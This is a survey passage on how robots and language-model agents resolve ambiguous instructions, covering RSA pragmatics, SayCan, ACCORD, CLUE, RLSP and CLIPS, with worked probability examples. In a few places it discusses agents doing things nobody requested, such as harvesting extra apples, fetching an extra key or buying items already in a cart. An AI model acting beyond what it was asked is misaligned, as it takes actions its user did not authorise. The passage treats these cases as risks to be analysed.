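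One response is to restrict the list, as Fox and Katzir (2011) do with rules for building alternatives out of the original sentence, much as von Fintel excluded "when and only when". Bergen and colleagues keep both alternatives and rely on cost. "Some but not all" takes more words than "all", so a speaker who means "some but not all" will more often settle for "some". With α = 1 and an extra cost of 2 for the long version, L1 gives "not all" a probability of 0.70. Bergen et al. consider this suggestive evidence that a model can allow every grammatical sentence as an alternative, provided that long sentences have a high enough cost.

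The same problem arises for "Check the kitchen and the bedroom". Suppose the owner could also have said "Check the kitchen, then the bedroom", which literally allows only the kitchen-first reading, or "Keep an eye on the kitchen and the bedroom", which literally allows only the patrol. If L0 starts with equal probabilities and α is 1, S1 assigns the original sentence probability 1 when the owner means that either order will do, and 0.25 when she means one of the other two readings. Combining these probabilities with the earlier priors gives the first row below.

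| Alternatives | Either order | Kitchen first | Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| "then" and "keep an eye on" | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Also "in either order", at no cost | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Also "in either order", at a cost of 2 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

In the second row, every reading has its own unambiguous sentence at the same cost, so the owner's words carry no information and the robot is left with its prior. The third row is almost the same as the posterior from the invented numbers (0.56, 0.06 and 0.38), but the cost of 2 is invented too. Three more words may be a real burden for someone leaving with a suitcase and almost none for someone typing a work order.

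Cost also can't explain why people attach special meanings to roundabout phrases. Someone who says "Get the door to close" instead of "Close the door" probably expects the door to stick. If the two sentences have the same literal meaning, S1 is less likely to use the long one than the short one by the same factor for every reading. That factor cancels when L1 compares the readings, so L1 interprets both sentences the same way. Bergen et al. show that the basic model fails here for any priors, costs and α. They fix it by making the speaker and listener uncertain about what the words literally mean.

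### Long instructions

To normalise S1, the robot has to sum over every alternative utterance, and for each one it has to evaluate L0 over every reading. This is easy with four words and three objects. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10^30 strings of ten words, and a robot that chooses among four moves at each of twenty steps has about 10^12 possible routes.

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, avoided the sums by considering only a few candidates. They trained one neural network, the base listener, to turn directions into actions, and another, the base speaker, to describe actions in words. Given some directions, the base listener proposed up to 40 action sequences. The system then picked the sequence with the highest value of

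P(directions | actions)^λ × P(actions | directions)^(1 − λ)

where the base speaker supplies the first probability and the base listener the second. The researchers tuned λ on separate data.

One of their examples is the direction "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The base listener took a long route that passed two objects but went too far. The base speaker gave "go to the sofa" a higher probability as a description of that route, so the combined system chose a shorter route. Nobody had to list "go to the sofa" as an alternative, because the base speaker spreads its probability over all sentences, and more probability for one description of a route leaves less for the others.

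The tests used SAIL, a collection of directions through simulated hallways, and the three domains of SCONE, in which people give five instructions in a row about beakers, figures or shapes. The numbers show the percentage of cases where the system reached the intended final state.

| Test | Base listener | With rescoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, single sentences, relative start | 68.4 | 71.6 | 3.2 |
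| SAIL, single sentences, absolute start | 59.6 | 64.4 | 4.8 |
| SAIL, whole routes, relative start | 24.8 | 34.1 | 9.3 |
| SAIL, whole routes, absolute start | 13.5 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| SCONE, beakers | 69.7 | 72.0 | 2.3 |
| SCONE, figures | 70.9 | 72.7 | 1.8 |
| SCONE, shapes | 69.6 | 69.6 | 0.0 |

(When the data didn't fix which way the walker first faced, a relative start set it 90 degrees away from the correct heading. An absolute start always used the same direction.)

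The gains were largest on whole routes, where an early misreading leads to errors in everything after it, but the improved system still failed on about two-thirds of them. Some of the benefit could have come just from combining more networks, so Fried and colleagues compared ten listeners and ten speakers with twenty listeners. The mixed group did better, by 3.1 points on single SAIL sentences and by 0.5 to 1.9 points on SCONE. This comparison didn't include whole routes.

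The same method helped far more when the system wrote directions and checked them against the base listener. It raised the rate at which people following the directions reached the goal by 12 to 46 points. *Learning Grounded Pragmatic Communication* (Fried, 2021) later extended the approach to routes through real buildings and more than doubled the success rate of the best earlier system. The new system also had extra training data written by the speaker network and a new way of representing movements, so the rescoring accounts for only part of the gain.

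All these results predate the current generation of language models, and they treat interpretation as choosing among finished routes. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that classical RSA is also limited to interpreting a single utterance in a world that doesn't change. The study plans a series of alerts with a dynamic version, which updates its model of the listener's beliefs as the situation changes. An assistant that receives instructions over an afternoon would need to update its model of the speaker in a similar way.

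### Inferring what the speaker values

RSA can also infer a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the speaker values it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a mushroom-picking game. Each mushroom's colour and texture add or subtract points. Green adds 2, for example, and spots add 1. A guide who knows the values can give a tourist an instruction ("take the spotted green one") or a description ("spots are worth 1").

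The speaker in this model cares about what the tourist will pick. Her utility is

U = (1/H) × (reward in the patch in view) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward over all possible patches)

where the horizon H is the number of patches the tourist will visit. With H = 1, only the present patch matters, and an instruction works best. With a larger H, a description is more useful because it also applies to patches the guide will never see. The listener doesn't know H, so it infers H together with the values. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking mainly of the mushrooms in front of her, and the listener then generalises more cautiously.

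Ninety-nine participants acted as guides and produced 2,772 utterances. A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 per patch from these utterances, and the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. Pragmatic listeners with a fixed horizon earned 0.83 for H = 1 and 0.91 for H = 4.

The improvement came entirely from instructions: pragmatic reasoning raised the average reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. The gain on instructions is large partly because the literal listener is very limited. If someone tells it to take the spotted green mushroom and a later patch has none, it picks at random. The pragmatic listener infers that whoever gave the instruction probably likes spots or green, and uses that to choose in other patches.

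The loss on descriptions came from a wrong speaker model, which assumed that speakers care only about the tourist's reward. Such a speaker should exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. The pragmatic listener therefore treated "spots are worth 1" as a statement that could mean some other number. The participants had nearly always told the truth, so the literal interpretation was nearly always correct. The loss remained even though Sumers and colleagues had chosen the rationality parameter, 3, that gave the best rewards on these same utterances.

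### Learning how a teacher uses words

A listener can also learn a speaker's habits from experience instead of assuming them. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) simulated a teacher and a robot that learns from it to stack blocks. The blocks were plain red, plain blue and striped blue, and each of the three goals was to bring one pair together. The teacher could name only one feature per block, so "Put blue next to red" fitted two of the goals.

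A naive teacher chose at random among the instructions that fitted the goal. A pedagogical teacher used only instructions that fitted no other goal, such as "Put red next to striped". The literal learner assumed throughout that the teacher was naive. The pragmatic learner began with the same assumption, but after each misunderstanding it lowered its own probability of using the wording that had failed.

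The naive teacher paired with the literal learner did worst. Using either a pedagogical teacher or a pragmatic learner improved the results, and using both gave the best results, with misunderstandings eventually stopping. The pragmatic learner also did well with teachers who preferred to mention colour or texture, whereas the literal learner couldn't use those preferences.

This learner still needs the teacher's help, though. Before acting, it restates its guess in other words and the teacher says whether the guess is right, which amounts to asking a clarifying question every time. A robot can't learn this way while its owner is unreachable.

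### RSA with language models

For most of RSA's history, researchers wrote the alternatives and their literal meanings by hand. Language models can now produce both. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a study of figurative language, has a model generate what else the speaker could have said. It also uses the model's probability for each sentence as a prior over utterances, so unusual sentences count for less. This prior has much the same effect as the cost term.

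Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) tested the separate parts of such systems in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*. Language models were good at proposing alternatives. When evaluating those alternatives, they did better on intuitive questions than on formal measures from linguistic theory. Listing the alternatives may therefore no longer be the main obstacle for a robot, but designers should still check the literal meanings and costs that a language model assigns.

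It is less clear that the extra reasoning improves interpretation. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a game in which a speaker gives a clue for a hidden number on a scale. For 75 on a scale from hot to cold, the clue might be "early winter". A language model acted as L0 and generated the alternatives, and α was 1. RSA did not significantly improve the models' guesses, and the strongest models were already close to human accuracy without it. It did improve the clues that the models wrote. Eight years earlier, Fried and colleagues had also found, with much weaker networks, that RSA helped more with producing language than with interpreting it.

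One possible reason is that a language model isn't a literal listener. It has learned from text by people who were already choosing their words for a reader. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models resolved 89% to 98% of underspecified building instructions in the expected way without any RSA layer. Using such a model as L0 may count the same evidence twice. In the scene with the cups, this would match the extra round of reasoning that took the robot from 0.89 to near certainty.

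Language models may also be a poor choice for the speaker. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models are better at judging whether an utterance is appropriate than at producing one. Building S1 from a language model's interpretations may therefore work better than asking the model directly how a person would phrase a wish.

The closest application to formal specifications is CodeRSA, by Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*. It picks one program out of ten that a language model has written for the same instruction. The model first describes each program in words, as a user who wanted that program might have done. These descriptions serve as the alternatives, and the programs then compete in pairs. For programs A and B, instruction I, and descriptions D(A) and D(B), the margin is

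[log P(A | I) − log P(A | D(B))] − [log P(B | I) − log P(B | D(A))]

A wins if the margin is positive. If the user's words are nearly the same as the description of B, replacing one with the other hardly affects the probability of A, so the first bracket is close to zero. The second bracket is large because a description of A makes B unlikely, and B wins. The final score combines the share of contests a program wins with its average probability across all the descriptions.

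Cao and colleagues tried this with four language models on three sets of programming exercises. CodeRSA had the best average accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations, ahead of ranking by probability alone and two other methods. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, so some of the gain may come from avoiding bugs rather than understanding the user better. In earlier work on programs, RSA helped with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, but not with spreadsheets. CodeRSA also leaves out the cost term, and it can't help if all ten programs reflect the same misreading of the instruction.

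## Using the surroundings to rule out readings

Bayes' rule and the RSA model both start from a list of readings with prior probabilities, and a robot can get much of this information from its surroundings. An *affordance* is an action that the surroundings currently make possible for an agent. Opening a door with a handle is an affordance for a robot with an arm, but not for a robot vacuum cleaner.

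If the owner says "Bring me a drink", the robot can use its surroundings in three ways:

- It can discard readings that it can't carry out, such as coffee if the house has none.
- It can weight the other readings by its chance of success, and so prefer a can on the counter to a jug on a high shelf.
- It can look for missing facts before it acts, for example by opening the fridge to see what is inside.

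A robot that discards or weights readings based on its abilities treats those abilities as evidence of what its owner wants. But she may not know that the coffee has run out, in which case the robot can't infer anything about her wishes from the empty jar.

### How people use affordances

Chambers, Tanenhaus and Magnuson (2004) tracked people's eye movements while they followed spoken instructions such as "Pour the egg in the bowl over the flour." Until the listener hears "over", the phrase "in the bowl" could identify the egg or give the destination. Two eggs were in view, and the researchers varied whether one or both were liquid. When only one egg was liquid, "pour the egg" was enough to identify it, so listeners at first took "in the bowl" to be the destination. When both were liquid, listeners needed the phrase to tell the eggs apart and took it as a description of the egg.

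Listeners had therefore ruled out the solid egg before they settled the grammar of the sentence. They couldn't have done this from the words alone, because "egg" covers both. Chambers, in *The role of affordances in visually situated language comprehension*, separates affordances, which come from looking at the particular object, from the restrictions that language places on a verb, such as "pour" going with liquids. The eggs were also in plain view, so listeners could assume that the speaker knew which one would pour.

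*Situated Language Understanding as Filtering Perceived Affordances* (Gorniak and Roy, 2007) turns the idea into a computational theory and tests it on commands that people gave each other in a computer game. Such commands often have very little content. *Speech, Space and Purpose* (Gorniak, Orkin and Roy) gives the examples "let's do that again" and "can you help me?", which a fellow player understands at once.

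In his thesis, Gorniak used a parser to work out what the players were trying to do from their actions. A parser normally analyses the grammar of a sentence word by word, but this one analysed a plan action by action. It predicted what could come next in each unfinished plan, and these predictions are the affordances that the utterance then filters. Suppose a gate opens only when two players pull two levers, and one player is already holding the first. If she says "Can you help me?", her words alone could mean many things, but the unfinished plan suggests that she wants the other player to pull the second lever.

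For Gorniak and Roy, an affordance depends on the players' purposes as well as on what is physically possible, but many later robotics papers use the word only for what is physically possible.

### SayCan

By 2022, robot designers could leave the question of purpose to a language model. The difficulty was that a language model doesn't know what a particular robot can do. If someone has spilled a drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in a system called SayCan, which chooses from a fixed list of short skills such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the can". Each skill gets the score

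P(skill is a right next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | present state)

The first probability comes from a language model and measures how likely the skill's description is to be the next line of a plan. The second comes from a value function, a network trained on attempts rewarded with 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output estimates the chance of success. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the plan and scores every skill again, until "done" scores highest.

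The product is the probability of making progress if a skill that fails makes no progress and a skill that succeeds makes progress with exactly the probability the language model assigned it.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human judges approved 84% of its plans, compared with 67% when the language model chose alone, and the robot carried out 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen, judges approved 81% of the plans and the robot carried out 60% of the tasks. Eleven of the instructions tested whether the system accounted for the current state, for example by asking for a can on the counter at different stages of the job. Judges approved 64% of these plans with the value function and 18% without it.

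The improvement on those eleven instructions makes sense. If the robot is already holding the can, it should skip "pick up the can" and go to the counter. Its goal is the same whether or not it is holding the can, and feasibility only helps it find the next step.

SayCan did less well when the instruction left the goal open. Judges approved 67% of its plans for instructions with general nouns, such as "Bring me a fruit". Ahn and colleagues also report trouble with requests for things like caffeinated drinks, and with negation ("a snack that isn't an apple"). They attribute this to the language models of the time, and found that having the model write an explanation before scoring helped with negation.

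### When the easy action wins

The product has a further problem that a better language model wouldn't fix. Suppose the owner asks for something to drink her wine from. The robot can see a wine glass, which it often fails to grasp, and a plastic cup. With invented numbers, the scores are:

| Skill | Right next step | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the wine glass | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
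| Pick up the plastic cup | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The robot picks up the cup, although the glass is twice as likely to be right according to the language model. This choice is defensible because the robot would probably fail to grasp the glass and has a better chance of making progress with the cup. But under this score, bringing the wrong object is no worse than bringing nothing. Suppose the glass and the cup are the only candidates and a failed grasp does no harm. If the harm from bringing the wrong one is more than a fifth of the value of bringing the right one, the robot should try for the glass.

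The owner's meaning doesn't depend on how clumsy the robot is. A system can report both that she probably wants the glass and that it may be unable to bring it, provided it keeps those two probabilities separate. Once it multiplies them and keeps only the highest-scoring object, the result no longer shows whether it chose a cup because she wanted it or because it was easy to grasp.

### The locked door

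Discarding impossible readings is the extreme case of this weighting, where a reading's chance of success is zero. It looks safer, since considering what the robot can't do seems pointless.

Suppose a robot in a hallway with three doors hears "Open the door." Door B is already open and the speaker can see that, so she doesn't mean B. Door A is closed. Door C is locked, and the robot has no key. C leads to the garden and the speaker is carrying a tray of seedlings, so before she spoke, the probability was 0.7 that she wanted C and 0.3 that she wanted A.

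A feasibility filter removes C, which leaves a probability of 1 that she means A. A SayCan-style product gives nearly the same result. If the chance of success is 0.95 for A and 0.02 for C, the normalised score for A is 0.95.

But somebody else locked the door this morning, and there is a 0.9 chance that the speaker doesn't know. If she knew, she wouldn't ask for C. If she doesn't know, she would ask for C in the same words as for A. The command therefore has a probability of 1 if she wants A and 0.9 if she wants C, and Bayes' rule gives

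P(A | "Open the door") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.93 ≈ 0.32

The lock has raised the probability of A only from 0.30 to 0.32. If the robot opens A, it will be wrong about two times in three.

The result depends on how likely it is that she doesn't know:

| Chance that the speaker doesn't know about the lock | Door A | Door C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
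| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The filter is correct only in the last row. Door A becomes the more likely reading once the chance that the speaker doesn't know about the lock falls below 3/7, or about 0.43. Even the last row assumes that a speaker who knows about the lock wouldn't ask for C, but she might if she thinks the robot has a key.

The same mistake can happen in the other direction. Suppose door A was jammed until the robot repaired it last night. There is a 0.9 chance that the speaker still thinks it is jammed and so wouldn't ask for it. If she wants A, the probability of the command is then only 0.1, and the posterior for A falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 0.05, even though A is the only closed door the robot can open.

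Feasibility therefore belongs in the interpretation only as the speaker sees it. Let b be a description of the surroundings that she might believe. The probability of her words is then

P(u | r, s, h) = Σ P(u | r, b) × P(b | s, h)

where the sum runs over everything she might believe. The robot's own knowledge s matters here only as evidence of what she believes. If the lock has a large red bolt on her side of the door, she has probably seen it, and if her brother locked the door while she was out, she probably hasn't. The soup example for the RSA model rested on the same distinction between what the robot knows and what the speaker expects it to know.

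The robot's actual abilities matter afterwards, when it chooses an action. It can't open C, but without asking a question it could look for the key or tell the speaker that the door is locked.

In the egg experiment, by contrast, the speaker and listener could see the same table, so a filter based on the listener's view would probably rule out the same readings as one based on the speaker's. The more information a household robot has that its owner lacks, the more readings a filter based only on the robot's view can wrongly discard.

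### What replaced SayCan

SayCan received feedback from the surroundings only through its value functions, and only when choosing a skill. Ahn and colleagues point to a successor that also gives the language model text describing the scene and whether the last skill worked.

*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches developed since then. Vision-language-action models turn an instruction and camera images directly into motor commands. In other systems, a language model translates the instruction into constraints, weights or waypoints, and a conventional planner computes the motion. Ravichandran and colleagues consider the second approach safer because direct control often lacks formal guarantees. A third group of systems plans with explicit probabilities about what the robot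 can't see, such as the location of a hidden object.

None of these designs needs to multiply scores as SayCan does, but a planner can still repeat the locked-door mistake. If its goal is "some door is open that was closed before", it will choose door A, because no valid plan opens door C.

Recent agents also inspect their surroundings much more before they act. This avoids some of the trouble with filtering, since a fact the agent has looked up can fill a gap in the instruction without the agent having to guess what the speaker wants.

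### ACCORD

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that use software on a person's behalf. In one example, a user asks the agent to order the items on a checklist she received by email. Her shopping cart already contains three other things from earlier browsing, and an agent that simply places the order buys those too.

They distinguish two kinds of failure. In an *incomplete* failure, the agent acts without looking up a fact the action depends on. For example, an agent that has to delete a payment card from every app deletes it from one and assumes no other app has it. In an *overlooked* failure, the fact is already in the agent's record of the task, but the action contradicts it. Facts are easier to overlook if the agent saw them many steps ago or in a long response.

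To see how common these failures are, Jiang and colleagues took 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps with a user's personal data, and ALFWorld describes household tasks in text. The agent was GPT-5-mini with ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning and acting.

| Benchmark | Incomplete | Overlooked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11 | 10 | 9 |
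| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |

The count of 20 overlooked failures in ALFWorld is probably too high. The script that assigned the labels counts a run as overlooked if the agent saw the object but never picked it up, skipped a step such as washing it, or didn't put it in the right place. An agent that knew all the facts but planned badly would get the same label. For AppWorld, a language model assigned the labels and had separate categories for faulty reasoning and for misreading the instruction.

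ACCORD adds a check before every *write*, which is an action that changes the state of the surroundings, such as sending a message or placing an order. In AppWorld, the check works like this:

1. The main agent proposes a write, and the system holds it back.
2. A second agent receives the proposal, the instruction and the record of the task so far. It goes through the explicit constraints in the instruction and looks for unverified assumptions, such as which "John" the user meant or whether the cart was empty.
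3. If the record doesn't settle a point, the second agent looks it up with calls that can't change anything.
4. It then approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, the main agent gets evidence or directions for further lookups, without the second agent's opinion, and proposes something new.

The main agent's own instructions also tell it to explore first and to inspect content instead of guessing. In ALFWorld, the second agent describes the current state before each action instead of approving or rejecting the action. The main agent chooses again after receiving that description.

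The results show the percentage of tasks that the agent completed:

| Test | Model | ReAct | ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | GPT-5-mini | 63.7 | 78.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 92.3 |
| AppWorld, normal | Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| AppWorld, challenge | GPT-5-mini | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1 | 69.8 |
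| ALFWorld | GPT-5-mini | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 80.7 | 88.1 |

In ALFWorld, the gain for each model was eight tasks out of 109. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises its own proposal without looking anything up, did worse than plain ReAct on both benchmarks with GPT-5-mini. According to Jiang and colleagues, it often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions about the surroundings.

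Much of ACCORD's gain comes from the added instructions. With GPT-5-mini on the challenge tasks, the instructions alone raised the score from 42.0 to 60.4, and the check before each write added only 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the check added 6.0. Telling the agent only to survey its surroundings at the start slightly lowered the score on the normal tasks, to 61.9. A general survey may miss a fact that matters twenty steps later, or the agent may have lost track of it by then.

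By its tenth write on the normal tasks, an agent with ACCORD had made about 40 lookups on average, compared with 24 without it. ACCORD also adds calls to a language model for every write.

These scores count completed tasks, so they don't measure how often the agent chose correctly between two readings. In the shopping example, the instruction was arguably clear and the agent only needed to know what was in the cart. The AppWorld check also lets doubtful cases through. The second agent is instructed to approve a write if it can't tell whether the write is correct, and after a set number of rejections the main agent's proposals go ahead anyway. The checklist also leaves out what the user knew when she wrote the instruction, so ACCORD could discover that door C is locked and still open door A.

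### CLUE

Ravichandran and colleagues built CLUE for robots that have no map and only a loose description of what to look for. One task was "locate the barrel with the hazardous content". The robot wasn't told where the barrels were, what the hazard was or how to recognise it.

A language model keeps a written record of what the robot has confirmed, what it still suspects, what it has ruled out and what it needs to find out. This record stands in for a full probability distribution, which would be too large to compute. As the robot moves, it builds a map that it can search with ordinary words. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the language model can try "backpack" and then "bag". The robot then inspects the candidate locations that the search returns.

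In the barrel task, one candidate turned out not to be a barrel. Tarps covered the other two, so the robot removed the tarps and read the signs underneath. CLUE also uses affordances in the narrow sense. The language model proposes actions it predicts are possible, and a grounding step rejects any that the robot can't match to its current map. But an object that isn't on the map yet may still exist, so the robot can keep looking for it.

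The researchers ran 15 tasks on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in two indoor areas and one outdoor area. CLUE completed 13, and an "oracle" version with step-by-step instructions completed 14. NLMaps, an earlier method that had the same map and actions but relied on the first search result, completed 3. On the nine laboratory tasks, CLUE completed 7, while a system that captioned everything in advance and searched the captions completed 2. Each task ran only once, so the one-task gap between CLUE and the oracle means little, but CLUE's lead over NLMaps is hard to explain by luck.

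In one failure, CLUE misread a request for "something to carry my robot outside" and suggested a packing box when the right answer was a cart. A box can be used to carry things, so checking feasibility didn't rule it out.

Looking works well for the barrels because the missing fact is written on a sign. CLUE's design assumes that the missing fact can be found in the surroundings, and that the surroundings don't change during the task. Inspecting door C more closely would confirm the lock, but it wouldn't show which door the speaker wants.

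### What a room shows about its owner

Sometimes the surroundings contain evidence of what people want, because people have arranged them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot ordered to go to a purple door. The shortest route runs through a vase, which Alice, who gave the order, forgot to mention. But she has been living in the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been walking around it on purpose.

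An intact vase can be strong evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose a person who doesn't care has a 10% chance of knocking it over each day, and a person who does care never breaks it. The probability that the vase is intact after 30 days is then 0.9^30, or about 0.04, if Alice doesn't care, and 1 if she does. If the two cases were equally likely at the start, seeing the vase intact after 30 days raises the probability that she cares to about 0.96.

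The algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for every feature of the room at once. Let w be a set of weights that says how much Alice values each feature, such as broken vases or apples in a basket. The probability of finding the room in its present state s is

P(s | w) = Σ P(history | w)

where the sum runs over all the sequences of actions that could have led to s. RLSP assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chooses actions that serve her values, much like the speaker in an RSA model. It looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, taking a prior over the weights into account, and adds them to the stated goal. A further number, which the designer has to choose, sets how much the stated goal counts.

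Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three simpler methods in small simulated worlds. The first follows only the stated goal. The second penalises every change to the features of the room. The third penalises actions, such as breaking something, that make other states harder to reach later.

| World | Stated goal only | Penalise changes | Penalise lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
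| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no stated goal | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the goal | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the toy train world, the method that penalises changes breaks the train at once to keep it in the same place. In the battery world, one battery is missing and the train is running, so RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run and puts in the other battery when it is due. The two penalty methods count using up a battery as damage.

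RLSP fails in the last world because Alice never had a reason to go near the vase. The vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP learns nothing about it and the robot walks through it. If RLSP isn't given Alice's starting point and treats every one as possible, some of her routes would have passed the vase. The intact vase then suggests that she cared about it, so the robot avoids it.

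The apple example shows a different risk. Alice has put two apples in a basket, and the robot goes on to harvest more without being told to. Shah and colleagues say it isn't clear that this is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks she has been at work. If she gathered the two apples in a few minutes, she probably wants apples, but if it took her a month, she probably hardly cares about them.

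The tests all used simple grid worlds, where the programmers had chosen the features by hand and given the robot a model of what every action would do. The method also covers only preferences that people have acted on. It would miss the preference for air with oxygen in it, for example, because nobody has to arrange a room to provide it.

When a robot interprets an instruction, the arrangement of the room mainly affects the prior P(r | s, h). If someone says "Put the books back" and every shelf is in alphabetical order, the robot has good reason to think she wants them in that order. Similarly, if people normally use door C every day and today it is locked, somebody probably wanted it shut, and a robot that finds the key should take that into account before opening it. RLSP would attribute that wish to Alice, because it assumes that one person arranged everything, but in a shared house the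 person who locked the door may not be the one asking the robot to open it.

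## Earlier actions, instructions and corrections

People often ask for help in the middle of a task, and what they have already done shows what they still need. If a woman has put three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?", a robot should bring three of each, even though she gave no number. The example comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose assistant CLIPS infers a person's goal from her actions and words together.

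### How CLIPS works

The name stands for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search. Inverse planning means working backwards from what someone does to the goal that would explain it. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for herself and the robot together, and that both her actions and her words come from this plan. The calculation has seven steps:

1. CLIPS lists the goals she could have and gives each the same prior probability.
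2. For each goal, it computes a joint plan π, which assigns a probability to every pair of actions that she and the robot could take in the current state s. The probability of a pair a is proportional to exp(−β × Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if they start with a. β is a rationality parameter like α in the RSA model, so a person with a high β nearly always takes the cheapest route. CLIPS averages over 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32.
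3. Each time she acts, CLIPS multiplies the weight of each goal by the probability of her action under the plan for that goal.
4. When she speaks, CLIPS runs each plan forward and picks out the salient actions, such as collecting a key. It assumes that she wants to convey a command c, which is a random selection of up to three of these actions (up to four in the household tests).
5. A language model that has seen a few examples of commands and matching sentences estimates P(u | c), the probability of her words given the command. Their probability under the plan is P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π), where the sum runs over all the commands.
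6. CLIPS multiplies the weights by this probability and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the posterior over goals and plans.
7. The robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of Q over the plans, weighted by the posterior.

A command can describe an object without identifying it, so if there are three red keys, "the red key" fits a plan that uses any of them. CLIPS chooses between such plans based on which goals they serve and whether the speaker's actions so far fit them. The speaker model in step 4 is simpler than an RSA speaker because it doesn't compare how a listener would interpret different sentences.

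### Why the robot's own actions don't count

To infer the person's plan, the robot should multiply by the probability of her actions only, even though the joint plan also covers its own. The robot chose its actions without knowing her plan, so they are not evidence of what she wants. An outside observer who watches two people carry out a shared plan should multiply by the probability of both people's actions.

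Suppose she has two possible goals, equally likely at first. The first requires the robot to fetch a key, so under the joint plan the robot would stand still at any given step with probability 0.2. The second requires no help from the robot, so the probability is 0.8. The robot stands still for three steps because it is waiting to learn the goal. If it counts its own inaction as evidence, the odds for the second goal rise to (0.8 / 0.2)³, or 64 to 1, and it concludes that she doesn't need help.

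CLIPS therefore multiplies only by the probability of her actions and words:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(u | s, π) × P(her action | s, π)

where g is the goal and Π means that the terms for all the time steps are multiplied together. Her reaction to the robot does count. If the robot picks up a blue key and she then walks towards the blue door, the new state includes the key in the robot's hand, and her walk is evidence about her goal.

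### The tests and the two red doors

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for a gridworld, a simple map of squares where a player collects one of four gems from behind locked doors. Another 25 problems took place in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals per scenario. This table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal:

| Evidence | Gridworld | Household |
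|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A random guess among the four gems would score 0.25, so actions alone were hardly better than chance in the gridworld. The researchers deliberately included problems where the words or the actions left the goal unclear. The results therefore show that CLIPS can combine words and actions, but not how often a real household needs this.

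A hundred people also judged 15 gridworld problems each. On average they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, and CLIPS's estimates correlated at 0.93 with their average ratings. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gave the true goal only 0.29. This baseline is of historical interest, since the model dates from 2023 and was given only the last frame of each animation.

In one problem, the player asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. Door 3 leads to both the blue and the green gem, and door 2 doesn't. Invented costs show how CLIPS chooses between them. Suppose door 2 is the quicker way to the blue gem, and the posterior is 0.6 for blue and 0.4 for green:

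| Robot's action | Cost if she wants blue | Cost if she wants green | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock door 2 | 6 | 16 | 10.0 |
| Unlock door 3 | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |

The robot unlocks door 3, although blue is the more probable goal and door 2 is the best choice for blue. It would unlock door 2 only if the probability of blue exceeded 9/11, or about 0.82. This rule does not take into account which door she had in mind. If she was thinking of door 2, she may be surprised, but she can still get her gem.

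CLIPS can also do more than the person asked for. In another problem, she requests one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the robot picks up both. This helps her if the robot has inferred her goal correctly, but otherwise it has done something nobody requested.

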